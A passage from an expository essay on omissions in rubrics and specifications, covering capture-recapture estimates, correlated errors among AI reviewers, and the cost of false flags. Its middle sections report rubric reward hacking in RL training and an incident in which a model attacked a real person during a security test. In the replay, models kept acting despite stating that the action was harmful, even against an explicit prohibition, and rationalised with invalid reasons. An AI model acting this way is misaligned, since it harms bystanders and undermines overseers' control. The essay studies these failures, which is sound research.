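Suppose someone asks what to do about sudden chest pain. The rubric for grading answers gives 3 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 1 point each for explaining the possible causes, the risk factors and the tests. An answer that says only to call an ambulance scores 3 out of 6, and so does an essay that covers causes, risk factors and tests but never mentions an ambulance. The rubric includes the vital criterion, but an answer can make up for missing it by meeting easier ones. Developers can reduce this problem by grouping criteria and giving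 credit only to answers that meet every criterion in a group.

Changing the scoring will not help if a criterion is missing altogether. The chest pain rubric has nothing about false statements, so a model could raise its score by adding claims about causes and tests, true or not. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this problem from mistakes by the model that does the grading. Even with a strong grader, training could produce a model whose answers won on the rubric but lost when similar judges compared whole answers without it. The rubric rewarded complete coverage more directly than it penalized wordiness, irrelevance and factual errors. As in the clinic, the listed qualities improved at the expense of those left out.

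That comparison can also warn of a missing criterion during training. If rubric scores rise while overall judgements get worse, the rubric is probably missing something. The comparison doesn't identify the missing criterion, and it won't detect the gap if the judges overlook the same thing as the rubric's writer.

Several recent methods are meant to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training starts. It also describes an earlier technique, Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random part of the rubric at every training step so that the model isn't always optimizing for the same criteria. This discourages the model from tailoring its answers to the rubric, but it can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the rubric during training in response to the model's answers. That seems better suited to cases like the one Shankar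 and colleagues studied, in which developers worked out some of their criteria only after seeing the output.

### When the model already has the missing fact

All these methods assume that a system will behave better once someone supplies what is missing. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, gives some reason to doubt this. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took harmful steps against a real person unconnected to the test, though no harm resulted. The model had described its target as part of a simulation, so the obvious explanation was that it did not know the person was real.

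Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested that explanation by replaying the situation in a safe simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model was working from a summary of its earlier progress, as models often do in long tasks. The researchers inserted into the summary up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the person was real and unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about its target.

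The added facts changed the model's answers but not its actions. After about four edits, it answered more often than not that continuing would be harmful and outside the limits of the task. Yet it continued in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 out of 25 samples.

An agent can go wrong because its instructions leave something out or because it fails to act on what they contain. In *AM-Bench*, agents broke rules that researchers had removed from their instructions, but nearly always obeyed those rules when they were included. Mythos 5, by contrast, had the relevant fact and could state what followed from it, but still failed to act on it. The explicit prohibition worked far better than the facts alone, so a reviewer who finds that a plan omits some bystanders should probably add a rule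 about them as well as noting that they exist. Still, 3 failures out of 25 is a high rate for a direct order, though the order was in the summary, and a model might have given it more weight in the user's own instructions.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, in which the wish to finish a task shapes the conclusions. When they asked it whether the person was real, it often gave reasons that didn't support its answer. For example, it noticed a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and inferred that the person must be an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. All the invalid reasons the researchers found, in this model and others, favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated. The evidence for motivated reasoning is indirect, since the researchers knew little about how Anthropic had trained the model.

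Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven in the replay often continued even after saying, when asked separately, that this would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, more often suspected it was being tested, so its restraint may not carry over to ordinary work. The replay was a simulation, and some models may have noticed, but the researchers don't think this undermines their main findings about Mythos 5.

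The models' answers to direct questions could still be useful. Before each risky step, a separate AI reviewer could ask, "Would this harm anyone outside the task?" This might stop a model that can identify a harm when asked but disregards it when acting. The reviewer would need to check the evidence independently, because if it relied on the acting model's reasoning, it could accept the same bad justification.

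## How can reviewers tell how much is still missing?

Reviewers can estimate how many omissions remain by searching separately and checking how much their lists overlap. In experiments on software inspections, these estimates were usually too low, and they were unreliable with fewer than four inspectors. The estimates also exclude omissions that none of the reviewers could have found. Adding more AI reviewers helps less than adding independent ones would, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

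### What an empty report is worth

A report with no flags can mean that the specification is complete or that the reviewer missed everything. Suppose half of a clinic's notes have an omission. Of the notes that the best ordinary AI judge in Fox and colleagues' test would pass, 49.5% would still have one, so a pass is almost no evidence that a note is complete. With their best prompt, the share falls to 40%.

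A team can measure what share of omissions a reviewer finds by planting some of its own. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, traces this idea to a 1972 proposal by Mills for testing programs. Suppose a team deletes ten requirements from a copy of its specification, and the reviewer flags four of them along with eight real omissions. If the reviewer also found 40% of the real omissions, there are 20 in total and the reviewer missed 12. Planted omissions are probably easier to find than real ones, so the reviewer may well have missed more.

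### Estimating the total from the overlap

Two reviewers can make an estimate without planting anything. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. For omissions, the formula is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of omissions that the two reviewers found, m is the number they both found, and N is the estimated total. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 omissions, the second finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the omissions the first one found. If she also found half of all the omissions, her 10 are half of the total, so the total is 20. Together the two found 16 (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 remain.

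That last number depends heavily on how many omissions the two lists share. With five shared omissions instead of six, the estimate would be 24, with 7 remaining. With seven, it would be about 17, with 2 remaining. Someone therefore has to decide carefully whether "no refund rule" and "cancelled orders not covered" are the same omission, and remove false flags before applying the formula. If each list also had ten false flags, all different, the formula would give 22 × 20 / 6, or about 73. If both reviewers find nothing, the formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0 and gives no estimate.

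With more than two reviewers, people often use an estimator by the statistician Anne Chao, which depends on how many omissions only one or two reviewers noticed. One version is:

N = D + (k − 1)/k × f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

A large number of omissions that only one reviewer noticed suggests that there are many more that nobody noticed. Suppose five reviewers find 20 different omissions between them. If 9 of these were found by exactly one reviewer and 5 by exactly two, the estimated total is about 25, so about 5 remain to be found. If the counts are 12 and 2 instead, the estimated total is about 38, so about 18 remain.

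*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied this version to reviews of 298 papers from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Two separate committees reviewed each paper, with seven or eight reviewers in total. The reviewers raised an average of 27 different issues per paper, and 81% of these issues were each raised by just one reviewer. The estimated total for a typical paper was about 90 issues. A single reviewer raised about 6% of the estimated total, and all of a paper's reviewers together raised 31%.

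These figures may exaggerate how much was missing. A language model matched comments that made the same point, and each match it missed would raise the estimate. Some of the criticisms were also wrong. A model checked concrete criticisms against the final versions of the papers and classified 18% as refuted by the text, though some of those may have been fair before the paper was revised. Criticisms that both committees made were refuted just as often as the rest, so agreement between reviewers didn't make a criticism more likely to be right.

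### How accurate the estimates were

Briand and colleagues tested these methods on requirements documents with a known number of defects. Software professionals at NASA read specifications for a cash machine, a car park and two satellite ground systems. The researchers then formed every possible team of a given size and compared each team's estimate with the known total.

The estimates were usually too low. With three inspectors, even one of the better methods had a median error of more than 27%. With four or more, the best methods had median errors of 5% to 16%. Chao's estimators were closest to the truth on average but occasionally gave enormous overestimates. The researchers preferred the jackknife, another estimator that allows for some defects being easier to find than others. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most later evaluations also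 recommended it, but that the field still needed experience using these estimates in practice.

A small error in the estimated total can mean a large error in the number of omissions left to find. If there are 20 omissions and reviewers have found 16, an estimate of 18 is only 10% too low, but it halves the number that seem to be left. Occasional wild estimates are also a problem, because a manager who has seen one may stop trusting the method. Briand, El Emam and Freimut reduced this risk in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* by switching between capture-recapture and a second method, which ranks defects by how many inspectors found each one, fits a curve, and extends it to the point where the expected number of finders drops below a half. Choosing between the two was as accurate as using either alone and avoided the extreme errors.

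Reviewers could try scaling up the estimates, since they tend to be low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, got better results with a correction based on experience, but their readers were looking for spelling and grammar mistakes. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) tried adjusting estimates by their errors on earlier inspections. It found theoretical limits to this method, and the data confirmed them.

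None of these experiments reports separate results for omissions. The known totals also include only defects that somebody eventually found, so the methods may have missed more than the error figures suggest.

### When reviewers miss the same things

The two-reviewer formula assumes that an omission found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This assumption fails whenever some omissions are easier to find than others. Suppose a specification has 10 easy omissions, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 10 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds 10 omissions, and 8.2 of these are the same. The formula gives a total of about 12. Together the reviewers have found nearly 12, so they would conclude that almost nothing is left, when about 8 omissions remain.

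The estimate doesn't include omissions that nobody could find. Two of Mars Polar Lander's programmers, for example, could have produced almost identical lists without either flagging the false signal from the legs. But the estimate can be too high if each reviewer looks for a different class of fault, as in Porter and Votta's scenarios, because their lists may hardly overlap even if together they have found nearly everything.

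Data from Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, can be used to test the formula directly with AI reviewers. The study planted 150 errors in 30 documents, which were programs, tutorials and scripts for talks. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The formula estimates the total number of errors as 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102. The two models found 85 between them, so the estimate implies that about 17 were still missing, but the actual number was 65.

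A program matched the models' reports to the planted errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand, so the exact counts are uncertain. Missing functions were among the harder errors to find. In the paper's detailed comparison of four reviewers, each found 14% to 21% of them, compared with 35% to 58% of factual errors.

### How similar are different models' mistakes?

Other studies find that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal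 question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Even unrelated models can agree on a wrong answer because it is tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this by measuring how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted other models. Pairs among their 38 models still failed together more often than expected. The effect was about half as strong for the pairs whose writing differed most in structure, as measured by how little space a compression program saved by storing their answers together. This measure could be a practical way to pick a second reviewer.

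Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the problem as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, a thousand models would be equivalent to no more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all have been wrong together.

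*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten AI judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that 21 combinations of model and prompt are worth about 2.6. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new model added more than a new prompt.

All of these studies measure wrong answers to questions that somebody asked. A reviewer who misses an omission never raises the question, and failures of that kind could be more or less correlated than wrong answers. Correlations also matter less if a team keeps every flag than if it takes a vote. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, less than the best single model at 91%. But at least one model was right on 98% of the questions. A person who checks each flag can catch something that only one model noticed, as with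 Kassab and AbdElhameed's merged lists.

The evidence from reviews supports using a second model, with some reservations. In Song's experiment, one review by each of two models found 57% of the planted errors, while two separate reviews by Claude found 43%. However, the pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer. *AACR-Bench* (2026), a test of code review, reports that a large share of the valid comments were each found by only one model. This low overlap is a good reason to use several models, but it also suggests that many valid comments were still missing.

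### What false flags cost

Adding reviewers also adds false flags. If an AI reviewer raises 100 flags and each takes five minutes to check, somebody spends more than eight hours checking them. If eight are real, precision is 8%, and each real omission takes about an hour of checking to find.

On average, finding each real omission takes the time per check divided by precision. An hour is worth spending to find an omission that would have destroyed a spacecraft, but not one that would have made a menu slightly confusing. Five minutes per check may also be optimistic, since checking a missing requirement often means asking a customer.

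Precision of 8% is low for code review. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) tested two Claude models on 50 real code changes and compared their flags with a list of problems that people had identified. Haiku 4.5 raised 56 correct flags and 116 false ones, and Sonnet 4.6 raised 30 correct and 55 false. If each flag took five minutes to check, finding each real problem would take about a quarter of an hour. Sonnet was slightly more precise but found far fewer of the problems (22%, compared with 41% for Haiku), so a team that compared only precision would have picked the model that missed more. Some of the "false" flags may have been real problems missing from the list.

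Reading the most severe flags first makes sense if the severity labels are reliable. In Song's experiment, the reviewers from other companies labelled 70% of their correct findings "major" or "critical", but also 55% of their false ones. In the example of 100 flags, someone who read only the flags with those labels would read about 56, of which five or six would be real. That would save more than three and a half hours but miss two or three real omissions, and precision would rise only from 8% to 10%. Claude's own labels separated correct findings from false ones better (55% and 28%), but using them would miss nearly half of the real omissions.

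Part of the problem is that a flag's severity is separate from the probability that it is right. A flag about patients receiving an overdose deserves attention before a trivial one, even if the overdose flag is probably wrong and the trivial one is certainly right. Reviewers could multiply severity by probability, but the AI's severity label doesn't include the probability.

### When to stop

Briand and colleagues describe two simple stopping rules that work badly. A team can compare the number of defects found with its historical average, but a low count may mean either a good document or a careless inspection. The team can also set a minimum number of defects to find, but inspectors may stop looking once they reach it.

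With an estimate of how many omissions remain, reviewers can follow a better rule and continue as long as the next review should save more time than it takes. Suppose about four omissions remain and another reviewer would find half of them in ten hours, including the time spent on false flags. The review is worth doing if an average omission would take more than five hours to deal with later. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) uses a similar idea for software tested by large groups of people online. It treats each batch of bug reports as a new capture and updates the estimated total as reports arrive.

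A high estimate is a good reason to keep reviewing, but the estimates tend to be too low, so reviewers can't rely on a low one to decide when to stop. They can also miss a single catastrophic omission if they look only at an average, so they need a stricter rule for hazards than for inconveniences.

Another option is to stop when a new reviewer adds almost nothing. The reviewers in Liu and colleagues' data never reached that point, as the sixth still added nearly as much as the third. One reviewer covered 20% of the issues raised by all of a paper's reviewers, two covered 35%, three 48%, four 60%, five 72% and six 83%.

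This rule can mislead when the reviewer is an AI, because a model may stop producing new flags while the specification still has gaps. Asking again in the same conversation can make the review worse. In Song's experiment, that was the only method that did significantly worse than a single review by the same model in a fresh session. A better test is whether a different kind of external reference adds anything new, such as a leg test after a checklist, or a customer after a language model.

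### How an AI's list affects the people who read it

People who see an AI's suggestions before making their own list may find fewer omissions as a group, even if each of them finds more. Suppose three people each find 40% of the omissions, independently of the others. Together they find 78%. If all three start from the same AI list and end up with the same 50%, each has improved, but the group finds only 50%. If they write their own lists first and then add the AI's, they could reach 89%.

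The estimate is also unreliable if reviewers all rely on the same list, because the formula only works when they search separately. If there are 20 omissions and every reviewer reports the same 10, the formula gives 10 × 10 / 10 = 10, so nothing appears to be missing.

Nobody has shown that the effect is this large, but AI suggestions do seem less varied than people's. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI-generated product ideas were slightly better on average but less diverse as a set. Better prompting restored some of the variety.

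Variety among reviewers isn't always desirable, because when they score papers, their differences are partly noise. Liu and colleagues gave reviewers a shared checklist to make their scores more consistent, and in a small study with 20 people, it brought their ranking of papers closer to the conference's own. But when reviewers look for omissions, the second contributes only by noticing things the first did not, and a shared checklist can draw everyone's attention away from what it leaves out.

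People may also accept wrong suggestions, as they did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment after an assistant had asked about their preferences. Someone reviewing flags could similarly add a requirement that nobody needs or assume that a long list is complete. Because people tend to endorse sensible-sounding goals that they are shown, a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the flags identified real omissions.

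In workshops that Govers and colleagues ran, an early version of their tool offered ideas every five to seven minutes, which participants found intrusive. They preferred to ask for hints, and mostly did so when they were stuck or short of time. One participant worried that the AI "can influence us, maybe we would come with different ideas". The workshops didn't test whether it was better to consult the AI before or after making a list.

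In the closest test of the order, by Bond and colleagues, students omitted more of their own goals when they saw sample goals first than when they started with a blank page. The sample goals were all similar, so a more varied AI list might do less harm.
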